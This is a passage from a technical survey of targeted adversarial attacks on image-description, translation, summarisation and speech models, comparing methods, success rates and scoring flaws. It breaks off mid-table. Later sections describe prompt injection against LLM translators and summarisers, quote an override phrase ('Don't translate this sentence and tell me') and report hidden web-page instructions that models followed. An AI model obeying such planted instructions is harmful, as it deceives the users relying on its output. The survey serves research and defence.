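Cropping the photograph was essential. Without it, the photograph came closest to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst, as also happened with AttackVLM's sentence matching. Random crops make it harder to overfit to the surrogates, because many parts of the photograph have to resemble the target. Cropping the target image as well made little difference. Using one encoder instead of three cut the success rate by about 40%.

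M-Attack's success rate also rose sharply with the pixel budget. On GPT-4o, it was 26% with a budget of 4 brightness steps, 82% with 8 and 95% with 16. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 1%, 5% and 29% for the same budgets.

### What now counts as a success

Li and colleagues judged each attack by having the hidden model describe both the altered photograph and the target image. A language model rated the descriptions' similarity from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.3 counted as a success. They also wrote a few keywords for each target image, such as "kid, eating, cake", and used GPT-4o to check which of them matched the altered photograph's description.

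| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | Every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |

The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle refers only to the first column for the three OpenAI models. On GPT-4o, 95 of the 100 images passed the similarity test but only 82 matched a keyword, so at least 13 counted as successes although their descriptions contained none of the target's keywords.

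*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same procedure and publishes the judge's instructions, which explain how this can happen. Descriptions that differ but share a general theme score between 0.3 and 0.5, labelled "related but not highly similar". Descriptions of the same subject start at 0.5. The judge must also ignore fine details.

M-Attack's 95% on GPT-4o therefore can't be compared with the 95.8% that Show-and-Fool achieved in 2018. Show-and-Fool had full access to the captioner and had to produce every word of a chosen sentence, while M-Attack had no such access and only had to get the model to describe roughly the right theme. M-Attack also changed the image far more, typically by about nine brightness steps, compared with half a step for Show-and-Fool's exact captions.

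A chat model can describe the same picture in different words each time, so requiring an exact caption would be unreasonable, and keywords allow a fairer comparison. Show-and-Fool got three chosen words into a caption 96.0% of the time, whereas M-Attack got every keyword into GPT-4o's description 13% of the time, even with another model judging the matches. Aafaq and colleagues' lowest METEOR threshold is probably the closest older equivalent of the 0.3 threshold.

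### Why M-Attack scores 34% in one paper and 95% in another

Sun and colleagues report success rates of 34% to 66% for M-Attack on five commercial models. They used the same budget and threshold as Li and colleagues, and 100 images from the same collection. The main difference is that these figures come from a version of M-Attack that uses a single CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, as its surrogate. Sun and colleagues' table also has results for a smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, and for the two together.

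| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, ViT-B/16 only | 43% | 50% | 26% | 25% | 21% |
| M-Attack, ViT-L/14 only | 65% | 66% | 34% | 53% | 42% |
| M-Attack, both encoders | 86% | 89% | 63% | 77% | 69% |
| DarkLLM | 67.7% | 64.6% | 58.6% | 63.6% | 60.6% |

GPT-4o is the only one of these models that Li and colleagues also tested. Adding a second encoder raised M-Attack's success rate on it from 65% to 86%, closing most of the gap to the 95% they reported. The original attack's third encoder may account for the rest, although with 100 images a difference of a few points could easily be chance. Success rates were lowest on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer than M-Attack.

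DarkLLM gives up some accuracy for convenience. The attacker writes an instruction, such as to make a model see a pair of stuffed bears. A small language model turns the instruction into a vector, and a generator network turns the vector into a pattern to add to the image. As in Aafaq and colleagues' attack, the generator doesn't take the photograph as input, so the same pattern can be added to any picture. Training took eight high-end graphics processors, but a new target then needs no further optimisation.

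The success rates in the table make DarkLLM look stronger than it is, because many of its successes must have been narrow. Its average similarity on GPT-4o was 0.28, which is below the threshold for success. It succeeded in 67.7% of attempts, so even if every failed attempt scored zero, the successful ones averaged at most 0.28 ÷ 0.677, or 0.41. M-Attack with two encoders averaged 0.47 over all images, including failures.

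M-Attack also scores much lower in Wang, Luo and colleagues' tests, at 47% on GPT-4o. Their targets were sentences drawn at random from MSCOCO, and GPT-4 judged whether the model's answer reached the target sentence, whereas Li and colleagues had compared descriptions of two images. Both changes could make success harder, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. The number of encoders can't explain the lower score, since Wang, Luo and colleagues used three, along with a budget of 16 and 300 steps.

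### Misleading a model and steering it

Wang, Luo and colleagues also counted how often an attack makes the model's answer wrong in any way. They compared M-Attack with their own SGHA-Attack, which they combined with M-Attack's procedure for these tests.

| Model | M-Attack, any error | M-Attack, target reached | SGHA-Attack, any error | SGHA-Attack, target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 47% | 97% | 79% |
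| Gemini 2.0 | 79% | 45% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 52% | 7% | 67% | 26% |

M-Attack made about half of Claude 3.5's answers wrong but steered only 7% to the target. *Chain of Attack* (2024) had already found that causing an error in large models is much easier than steering them to a chosen answer. When Wang, Luo and colleagues ran that paper's attack on LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 72 billion parameters, it caused an error in 60.3% of cases and reached the target in 10.6%.

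SGHA-Attack is designed to close this gap by giving the optimiser more information about the target. An image generator draws several pictures of the target sentence, and the attack keeps the five that fit the sentence best according to CLIP. Averaging over five pictures reduces the influence of accidental details in any one of them, such as a particular background. The attack also matches features in several of the encoder's intermediate layers, whereas earlier attacks matched only the final output.

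With a budget of 8, the attack reached the target in 73.4% of cases on LLaVA-NeXT and in 89.4% to 95.7% on four other open models. On LLaVA it reached 96.4%, and even AttackVLM's illustration matching reached 61.0%, although Zhao, Pang and colleagues had found almost no effect on that model. The choice of surrogate may explain the difference. Wang, Luo and colleagues also give settings for larger surrogates such as ViT-L, and LLaVA's own image encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. If they used ViT-L against LLaVA, the attack had access to much of the target model, although the test was meant to be black-box.

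Halving the budget to 8 and running only 100 steps reduced SGHA-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 79% to 20%, and on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. Some successful attacks at the higher budget left visible traces. In one, the target was a cat sitting between a window and blinds, and Claude 3.5 described a "stylized or glitchy digital rendering" of a cat near a window.

### Models released in 2026

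Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the newest tests in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They found that their earlier attack, M-Attack, was inefficient because successive steps changed the image in almost unrelated directions. The gradients from one random crop and the next had a cosine similarity close to zero, even when the crops overlapped heavily.

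They trace this partly to the encoders, vision transformers that divide an image into a fixed grid of patches. If a crop shifts by a few pixels, every patch contains slightly different content, and the gradient changes sharply. Randomly cropping the target image made the problem worse by changing the target at every step.

Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops before each step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ², and the random parts of different crops' gradients have an average correlation ρ, the average over K crops satisfies:

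variance ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρ × σ²

With ten crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth of the original. With a correlation of 0.2, it can be as high as 28%, and each further crop helps less. M-Attack-V2 also replaces the heavy cropping of the target with two similar pictures from MSCOCO, reuses gradients from earlier steps, and uses four CLIP encoders instead of three. Together these changes raise the similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2.

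These are the success rates with a budget of 16 on 100 pairs of images. GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge, and the threshold was again 0.3. The third column adds two encoders from outside the CLIP family.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | V2 with two more encoders | V2, every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% | 18% |
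| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% | 35% |

The order of the companies has reversed since 2025. The original M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and 98% against GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, but only 40% against GPT-6 Astra. Claude was the hardest target in 2025, with attack success rates of 29% to 37%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is now one of the easier ones. Part of the change may come from a change of judge, because GPT-4o rated the older models. The same judge rated Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, so this can't explain the gap between them. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't explain why the GPT-6 models were more resistant.

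The exact percentages are less reliable than they look in the table. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, the paper gives 76%, 72% and 58% in different tables for what appears to be the same setting. A larger test with 1,000 pairs is probably more reliable, and its figures are lower. M-Attack-V2 reached 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, compared with 26% to 32% for M-Attack. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash remained easy targets, at 97% and 88%.

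The paper also reports 1% to 4% for SGHA-Attack on these six models, but this is weak evidence against the method. Zhao, Li and colleagues had to use the target image in place of SGHA-Attack's generated pictures, which weren't publicly available.

Smaller changes still work on some models. With a budget of 8, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against Grok 4.7 and 69% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 44% to 51% against the GPT-6 models. With a budget of 4, it succeeded on 57% against Grok 4.7 and at most 20% against the other models tested, which didn't include Claude.

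People can see some of these changes if they look for them. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed participants 25 altered and 25 untouched images and asked which were altered. With a budget of 16, participants identified 42% of the altered images and wrongly suspected 2% of the untouched ones. With a budget of 8, they identified 27.4% and wrongly suspected about 7%.

Models that reason about images before answering were no safer. M-Attack-V2 succeeded with 98% of images on OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture. In some cases o3 identified the centre of the image as odd and zoomed in on it, but still gave a description close to the attacker's target.

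## Making chosen words appear in a translation or summary

Translation and summarisation models are difficult to attack both because their input is text and because their output is a whole sentence. Cheng and colleagues attacked both kinds of model with Seq2Sick, which they posted in 2018 and published in 2020 at AAAI, an AI conference. Their main goal was to make one, two or three chosen words appear anywhere in the output.

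Seq2Sick trained its summariser on 380,000 pairs of texts from Gigaword, a news collection, and its translator on 453,000 pairs of English and German sentences. Both were LSTM networks, a kind of recurrent network, and worked on whole words. The attack loss is nearly the same as Chen and colleagues' keyword loss for captions, including the gate that stops two keywords from competing for one position. The new part of the attack is how it searches for the altered text.

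### Why taking the nearest words at the end fails

The model represents the i-th input word by an embedding x_i, and the attacker looks for a change δ_i to add to it. The simplest method is to minimise the loss without constraints and then replace each altered vector with the nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues tried this on 100 Gigaword texts, and it failed on all of them.

They blame the curse of dimensionality: points in a space with many dimensions tend to lie far apart. One version of their summariser used 300-dimensional embeddings. Splitting each dimension in half gives 2³⁰⁰ regions, or about 10⁹⁰, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words leaves almost all of them empty. An optimiser that moves freely will probably end up in an empty region. The model never received vectors from these regions in training, so a low loss there is a poor predictor of the loss at the nearest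 word.

### Three ways of staying near real words

Seq2Sick's main remedy is projection, which maps the input back to real words after every step of the search. The program therefore computes each gradient for a sentence that someone could type.

Projection alone doesn't limit how many words change, so the attack also needs a penalty on the size of the change. The usual choice for images is the squared length of the change, but Cheng and colleagues found that this altered almost every word. They used group lasso instead, which treats all the numbers in one word's vector as a group and adds up the lengths of the groups without squaring them:

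squared penalty = ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_N‖²

group lasso = ‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_N‖

To illustrate the difference with two words, suppose moving the first word's vector by one unit lowers the loss by 3, moving the second word's vector by one unit lowers it by 1, and the attack must lower the loss by 3.

| Change | First word moves | Second word moves | Squared penalty | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
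| First word only | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both words | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The squared penalty is lower when the change is spread over both words, because squaring a small number makes it smaller still. Under group lasso, the penalty is lower when the whole change goes into the word that matters most and the other word stays unchanged.

In the search, group lasso takes the form of a shrinkage step, where η is the step size and λ₁ the weight of the penalty:

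new δ_i = δ_i × max(0, 1 − ηλ₁ / ‖δ_i‖)

This step shortens each word's change by the same amount, ηλ₁, or sets it to exactly zero if its length is ηλ₁ or less. With ηλ₁ = 0.5, changes of length 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3 become 1.5, 0.3 and 0. The corresponding step for a squared penalty of the same weight would halve all three, to 1.0, 0.4 and 0.15, and would never bring any of them to exactly zero, however often the program repeated it.

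The third remedy is a penalty on the distance between each altered vector and its nearest real word. Cheng and colleagues call it gradient regularization, although it doesn't penalise gradients. It is meant to keep the search out of regions where even the nearest word is far away.

It isn't clear how much this penalty contributes. Right after a projection every vector matches a real word, so the penalty is zero, and pulling a vector straight towards its nearest word doesn't change which word is nearest. The penalty should therefore matter only if the program takes several steps between projections. The paper mentions experiments on the importance of each remedy but doesn't report their results.

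### One step of the search

Put together as a descent method, one round of Seq2Sick looks like this:

1. Run the model on the current sentence and compute the gradient of the attack loss for every word's vector.
2. Move every vector against its gradient: δ_i becomes δ_i − η × gradient.
3. Apply the shrinkage step to every δ_i.
4. Replace each x_i + δ_i with the nearest word in the vocabulary, and begin the next round from that sentence.

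The published listing differs from this in three ways. It sets each change to zero before testing its length, shrinks the changes before taking the gradient step, and adds the gradient instead of subtracting it. Adding the gradient would raise the loss, so these are evidently slips.

Suppose the shrinkage is 0.2 and a word's nearest neighbour lies 1.0 away, in the direction of the move. If the gradient step moves the vector by 0.9, shrinkage reduces that to 0.7, which is past the halfway point, so the neighbour replaces the word. If the step moves it by 0.6, shrinkage reduces that to 0.4, and the projection restores the original word. A word therefore changes only if its gradient is large enough, and the program discards smaller moves at the end of the round.

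The search considers every position at once, whereas a greedy search tries replacements one at a time and has more to try as the text gets longer. Each round needs one backward pass through the model. The slowest part is finding the nearest word for every position, which takes longer with a larger vocabulary.

### Changing every word of the output

Cheng and colleagues didn't report untargeted attacks, because their method easily reached 100% and the only difference might be an unimportant word such as "the". They set a harder goal, the non-overlapping attack, in which the new output should share no words with the old one. Its loss adds one term for each position in the original output:

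max(−ε, original word's logit − best other word's logit)

A term reaches its minimum once any other word's score exceeds the original word's by ε at that position.

The test of success also compares words position by position. One attack counted as a success when it changed a summary from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world", which keeps "a", "the" and "world" but in different positions. By this test the attack succeeded on 84.2% to 86.0% of summaries, depending on the collection, and on 89.4% of translations. Those rates would presumably be lower if surviving words anywhere in the output counted as failures.

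### How many words Seq2Sick could force

For the keyword attack, Cheng and colleagues drew the keywords at random from the output vocabulary, leaving out very common words. In the table below, BLEU compares the altered input with the original, so a high score means the attacker changed little. The last column is the average number of changed words divided by the average text length, which was 30.1 words for Gigaword and 11.5 for the sentences to translate.

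| Task | Goal | Success | Input BLEU | Words changed | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword summaries | 1 keyword | 99.8% | 0.801 | 2.04 | 7% |
| Gigaword summaries | 2 keywords | 96.5% | 0.523 | 4.96 | 16% |
| Gigaword summaries | 3 keywords | 43.0% | 0.323 | 8.86 | 29% |
| Gigaword summaries | every word changed | 86.0% | 0.828 | 2.17 | 7% |
| English–German translation | 1 keyword | 100.0% | 0.705 | 1.8 | 16% |
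| English–German translation | 2 keywords | 91.0% | 0.303 | 4.0 | 35% |
| English–German translation | 3 keywords | 69.6% | 0.205 | 5.3 | 46% |
| English–German translation | every word changed | 89.4% | 0.349 | 3.5 | 30% |

The paper's abstract describes high success rates from changing fewer than three words. This is true for single keywords and for non-overlapping summaries, but forcing two keywords took four or five changes. Forcing three keywords into a translation meant changing almost half of a typical source sentence, which is hard to call a slight alteration.

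Results for summaries were similar on two more collections of news texts, DUC2003 and DUC2004. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on both with one keyword and just under 88% with two, but only 38.3% and 37.4% with three. In contrast, Chen and colleagues' captioning attack succeeded 96.0% of the time with three keywords. This is probably partly because images allow much finer adjustments than text. Chen and colleagues also took their keywords from a single caption, so the words usually belonged to one scene, while three random words from a news vocabulary may have nothing to do with each other.

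Three keywords were easier to force into a translation than into a summary. A translation follows its source closely, so changing three source words can change three words of the output, whereas a summary leaves most of its source out. But if the attacker gets a word into the translation by putting its English equivalent into the source, the model has translated that word correctly.

The near-perfect rates for one keyword also depended on the model. Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate was 17% lower against a transformer that worked on pieces of words, which would leave it at about 83%, and that the input BLEU score was 0.13 lower. They attribute these drops to the transformer's design, but the change from whole words to pieces of words could also have contributed, and they didn't test the two separately.

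In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tested Seq2Sick with its original settings on an English–Chinese transformer. The success rate for one keyword was lower still, at 59.2%, and they judged 44% of the altered texts invalid.

### Choosing the position again at each step

Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, used another form of gradient steps followed by projection. At the start of each round, their program finds the position in the translation where the keyword's logit is closest to the highest logit. It then raises the keyword's log-probability at that position. The best position can shift as the sentence changes, and the attack succeeded much less often when they chose the position only once, at the start of the attack.

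Seq2Sick is similarly flexible, since its loss uses whichever position is currently easiest for the keyword. The two attacks differ more in how they measure similarity. Seq2Sick compares words by the translation model's embeddings, in which neighbouring words don't always have similar meanings. Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained a conversion from those embeddings to the embeddings of GPT-2, reasoning that a language model captures meaning better. They penalise the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between old and new tokens, and use the same space to find the nearest real token.

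Examples from a related attack, *TransFool* (2023), support this choice. The changes were easier to notice when the attack used the translation model's embeddings instead of a language model's.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also say that adding up these distances ensures that only a few tokens change. This doesn't quite follow, because cosine distance behaves like a squared penalty for small changes. Turning a vector by 10 degrees gives a distance of 0.015 and turning it by 20 degrees gives 0.060, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the penalty. Small changes to many tokens therefore add little to the total, as they do with the penalty that Cheng and colleagues rejected. Projection probably does more to keep tokens unchanged, since it undoes small moves.

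Their projection rule also avoids a weakness in Seq2Sick's. The program restarts from the projected sentence only if it hasn't already tried that sentence. Otherwise, it continues from the unprojected vectors, so several small steps can add up until a vector reaches a different word.

The search stops as soon as the keyword appears in the translation. If it fails with a similarity penalty weight of 10, the program tries again with a weight of 4 and then 1.

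### Forcing "guerre" and "Krieg"

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian translation models on 1,000 English-to-French and 1,000 English-to-German sentences. In one set of tests, the keyword was always the word for "war" ("guerre" in French and "Krieg" in German). In the other, it was the n-th most likely word, a type of target they took from Ebrahimi and colleagues. To choose this word, the program ranks the candidates at each position of the translation, finds the position where the n-th candidate comes closest to the most likely one, and uses that n-th candidate as the keyword.

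The similarity scores in the table come from a separate sentence encoder, which compares each altered source with the original. The researchers calculated them only for successful attacks.

| Language | Keyword | Success, new attack | Success, Seq2Sick | Similarity, new attack | Similarity, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | guerre | 99.3% | 86.7% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| French | 2nd likeliest | 76.1% | 69.3% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
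| French | 10th likeliest | 80.8% | 63.9% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| French | 100th likeliest | 85.5% | 61.9% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| German | Krieg | 83.8% | 27.4% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| German | 2nd likeliest | 78.6% | 68.7% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| German | 10th likeliest | 75.3% | 61.7% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| German | 100th likeliest | 80.8% | 62.6% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The new attack succeeded more often in every row. It was also faster, inserting "guerre" in 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 38.4 seconds for Seq2Sick. The similarity scores are harder to compare because the two attacks succeeded on different sentences. An attack that also succeeds on difficult sentences probably has to change them more, which lowers its average similarity score.

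The new attack succeeded less often with the second most likely word than with the hundredth, or with "guerre" or "Krieg". Seq2Sick did better with the second most likely word than with the hundredth, as one would expect. Sadrizadeh and colleagues report that their attack's success rises with n but don't explain why. One possible reason is that "guerre" has a plain English equivalent that the search can put into the sentence, whereas a high-ranking candidate might be a word ending or a fragment that no single English word produces. The falling similarity scores suggest that the search also made larger changes for less likely words.

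Seq2Sick's 27.4% for "Krieg" is unusually low. The paper prints the keyword in lower case, although German nouns are capitalized. If the program also searched for the lower-case form, which rarely stands alone in German, that might partly explain the low figure. Cheng and colleagues had reported 100% for single German keywords, but on an older model and on sentences less than half as long.

Some of the forced words do little harm. One source sentence says that not one dollar of a "rescue package" should go on "additional bureaucracy", and the target was "programme", the second most likely French word. Changing "bureaucracy" to "workforce" made the translator write "programme de sauvetage" instead of "plan de sauvetage", even though the changed word is nowhere near the forced one. But "programme" is a good translation of "package" here, so a French reader would get the same message apart from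 the word the attacker swapped. Seq2Sick instead replaced "package" itself with "Programs".

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also treat a larger drop in the translation's BLEU score as a sign of a better attack. By that measure, their attack did better in seven of the eight comparisons, all except "guerre". The measure makes sense if the attacker wants to damage the translation, but an attacker who wants to plant one word in an otherwise normal translation would prefer a smaller drop.

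### Forcing a whole sentence through speech

Speech translators take continuous input, so an attacker can adjust the sound in tiny steps and needs no projection. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* to try to make translators output complete sentences such as "Shame on you" and "Don't waste my time anymore". They had full access to two kinds of model, Seamless and Canary.

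The attack's loss adds up the negative log-probability of every token in the target sentence, much like Chen and colleagues' loss for exact captions, but it does this for several output languages at once. A tanh function limits the loudness of the added sound, and a filter confines the sound to frequencies between 1 and 4 kilohertz. The attack also worked on output languages left out of the optimisation, and it worked better on them when the optimisation covered more languages. Success depended on the output language but hardly on the language of the original recording.

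The attacker can also choose wording that the model tends to produce. Liu and colleagues had Seamless translate the target sentence into other languages and back again, then used the version that came up most often. For example, "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?" This increased the success rate, especially for languages not used in the optimisation.

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output is close enough in meaning to the target, even if the words differ. For each target, they had ChatGPT write six paraphrases, measured how similar each was to the target, and used the lowest score as the threshold. "Have you no shame?" scores 0.56 against "Shame on you" on one of their two measures, while a sentence about a late bus scores 0.05. Their test is therefore stricter than requiring a shared theme but looser than Chen and colleagues' requirement of an exact match.

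A second version of the attack uses music instead of speech. Liu and colleagues had noticed that these models translate pure music into sentences, so they adjusted the inputs of a music generator until the models translated its music into the target sentence. An attacker could reuse such a piece in any video or play it in a conference room.

### Large language models as translators and summarisers

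Recent research on language models less often uses gradients to search for inputs that force a chosen word into a translation or summary. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) has the untargeted goal of making texts harder to translate. *TFL* (2026) uses a loss that promotes chosen keywords in a language model's answers, but the attacker lowers this loss by flipping bits in the model's weights, without changing the input.

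The attack most similar to Seq2Sick, from *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024), replaces words in a chatbot prompt with synonyms so that the model mentions a chosen brand, political party or country more often. The attacker is a service that suggests prompts. The attack ranks candidate prompts by a loss that is low when the model is likely to produce one of a set of target words, which for Apple would also include "MacBook". In the best case, the share of answers that mentioned the target rose by 78.3 percentage points, and people in a user study couldn't tell the altered prompts from ordinary ones. The attack doesn't require a mistranslation, and a recommendation usually has no single correct answer, so the altered answers are biased rather than plainly wrong.

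An attacker can also write an instruction into the source text, as with classifiers built on language models. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested this on systems entered in that year's WMT translation competition and on general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Each text was a question that the system should have translated. One attack put "Don't translate this sentence and tell me" before the question. Another gave a finished translation of a different phrase, then an instruction to answer the question. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged whether each output was a translation or an answer. These are the shares it classed as answers.

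| System | Plain question | "Don't translate" | Finished translation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online translators | 7% | 14% | 32% |

The first column shows roughly how often the judge was mistaken, since the plain questions contained no instruction to answer them. Miceli-Barone and Sun conclude that online translators and tuned models resist the attacks best. This is clearly true for the direct instruction, but the second attack got an answer from online translators almost as often as from general models. The attacker has some influence over the answer by choosing the question, but the tests didn't require any particular word to appear.

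Google moved its Translate service to Gemini models in late 2025, and the same trick worked on the new version. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, a user could get the service to answer a question by entering it in Chinese with an English instruction below it. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the original tests on 7 February 2026. All but one still worked, though a question about consciousness worked only about half the time.

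For summaries, the attacker can hide the instruction in a web page. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, hid instructions in 140 pages, using places visitors don't see, such as comments in the code. They judged the summaries by hand and found that Llama 4 Scout had followed the hidden instruction in 41 (29%) and the smaller Gemma 9B in 22 (16%). In one case, the model followed an instruction to summarise a page of customer reviews in the voice of a pirate.

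Hidden instructions of this kind are already in use. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed 15,387 instances. Three of the ten most widespread templates are instructions to output a fixed string or message, which is the simplest form of keyword attack. These three account for about 2,000 instances, or 13%.

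The researchers then had 13 models summarise pages that contained such instructions, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, in up to 8% of cases. When the input kept the structure of the page, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are far below those reported by Verma and Yadav, who wrote their own instructions and tested only two models. The lower rates cover every kind of instruction, so they don't measure how often a model repeats a chosen string.

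A speaker in a meeting can try something similar without instructing the model. *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Evron and Schneier, 2025) describes people who phrase their remarks so that an AI notetaker will treat the remarks as important and put them in the summary. The paper gives no success rate, and a summary that repeats what someone emphasised may be accurate.

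## Making a word disappear from the output, or swapping it for another

A mute attack removes a word from the output, and a push attack replaces one word with another. Both are stricter than keyword attacks because the other words should stay the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced both attacks in 2018 for translation models that process their input letter by letter.

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue for testing attackers on a specific goal, because the amount of damage is a poor measure of an attacker when almost any edit breaks the system. In their untargeted tests, which made one edit to every word, random edits did nearly as much damage as edits chosen with gradients. On French texts, the translator's BLEU score fell from about 38 without an attack to 4.3 with the best letter replacements and 7.0 with random ones. When the edit swapped two neighbouring letters, random choices even did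 slightly more damage in German and Czech.

The models translated French, German and Czech into English. Each was trained on 122,000 to 235,000 pairs of sentences from TED talks, and they made many mistakes even on unaltered text. In one example, the German-English model translated "1901" as "1931" and "Frankfurt" as "France".

### Two losses and four edits

Write J(x, w) for the translator's loss on an output word w when the input text is x. The loss is high when the model gives that word a low probability. If t is the word to remove and t′ is its replacement, the two attacks are:

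mute attack: raise J(x, t)

push attack: lower J(x, t′)

Neither formula has a term for the other words of the translation, so the search favours the letters that most affect the chosen word. The rest of the translation often stays the same because most of the input hasn't changed.

A mute attack succeeds if the chosen word disappears from the translation, whatever replaces it. For example, inserting two letters into the name "Auguste" to make "Afuiguste" changed "Augustine" to "Rutgers" in the translation. A push attack has to make the model rank one particular word above tens of thousands of others. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people could use mute attacks to keep sensitive details out of a translation, or to reverse its meaning by removing a word such as "not" or "joked".

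The program can replace a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter or insert one. It estimates the effect of each edit from the gradient, as HotFlip does. One push attack used three of the four edits on a sentence about a violin maker and psychotherapist. It replaced a letter of "Psychotherapeut" with a 6, swapped two letters and inserted an i, which gave "Psy6hothearpeiut". This changed the man's description in the translation from "a therapist's therapist" to "a psychopath". As a side effect, "wizard maker", which was already a mistranslation of violin maker, changed to "brick maker".

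The researchers allowed an edit only if it produced a word outside the model's vocabulary. Otherwise an attacker could change "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), and "nude" would be a correct translation.

### Choosing several edits

On the German test set, the estimated and actual increases in loss had a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean that they ranked the texts identically. The estimates are good enough for choosing promising edits, but errors can build up over a series of edits.

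For mute attacks, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a greedy search, making one edit at a time. Push attacks are harder, so they used beam search with a width of five. They also changed how the search ranks partly edited texts. HotFlip added up the gradient estimates for all the edits so far. The new version worked better, using the losses already measured and estimating only the effect of the next edit. With a beam of five and 16 edits, the search takes roughly 80 forward and 80 backward passes through the model.

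Both attacks could make edits equal to at most 20% of the characters in the text, but they could use all of these edits on one word. An 81-character German sentence about war no longer being a competition between states allows 16 edits. To replace "competition" with "throwaway" in the output, the attack changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no reader would mistake for a typing error, and left the other words intact.

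### Scoring an attack against a perfect one

A successful attack should change one word and nothing else, so Ebrahimi and colleagues compare each result with an imaginary perfect attack. Call the original translation T and the translation after the attack T_adv. The perfect result, T_p, is T with only the chosen word changed. For a push attack it contains the new word, and for a mute attack it contains a marker for an unknown word. The attack succeeds if

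BLEU(T, T_adv) ÷ BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. A higher α demands that more of the translation survive.

In the war example, the original translation was "A war is no longer a competition between states, like it used to be." A perfect push attack would replace only "competition" with "throwaway". The actual attack replaced it with "throwaway planet" and also changed "like" to "as". These are the shares of each translation that match the original, counting punctuation marks as words.

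| | Perfect attack | Actual attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 15 of 16 | 14 of 17 |
| Pairs | 13 of 15 | 11 of 16 |
| Runs of three | 11 of 14 | 8 of 15 |
| Runs of four | 9 of 13 | 5 of 14 |
| BLEU | 0.815 | 0.573 |

The ratio is 0.573 ÷ 0.815, or 0.70, as Ebrahimi and colleagues also report. The attack would pass at α = 0.6 and fail at α = 0.8. In another example, they replaced "feminist" with "ruin" and changed nothing else, so the ratio was 1.00. A mute attack that removed a swear word scored only 0.52 because much of the rest of the sentence changed too.

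Dividing by the perfect score makes short and long sentences comparable. Changing one word of the nine-word sentence about the policeman and the protesters lowered its BLEU score to 0.75, while the same kind of change here lowers it only to 0.815. Both attacks are perfect, so both get a ratio of 1.

However, an attack that fails completely can still pass under this formula. If the translation stays the same, BLEU(T, T_adv) is 1 and the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.815, or 1.23, which passes at any threshold. The researchers must also have checked that the word had disappeared, or that the new one had appeared, but the published definition doesn't include this check.

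### How much the gradient helped

Access to the gradient made a large difference for mute attacks. The random attacker in this comparison randomly picks one of the four edits and where to apply it.

| Source language | Edits, with gradients | Edits, random | Queries, with gradients | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
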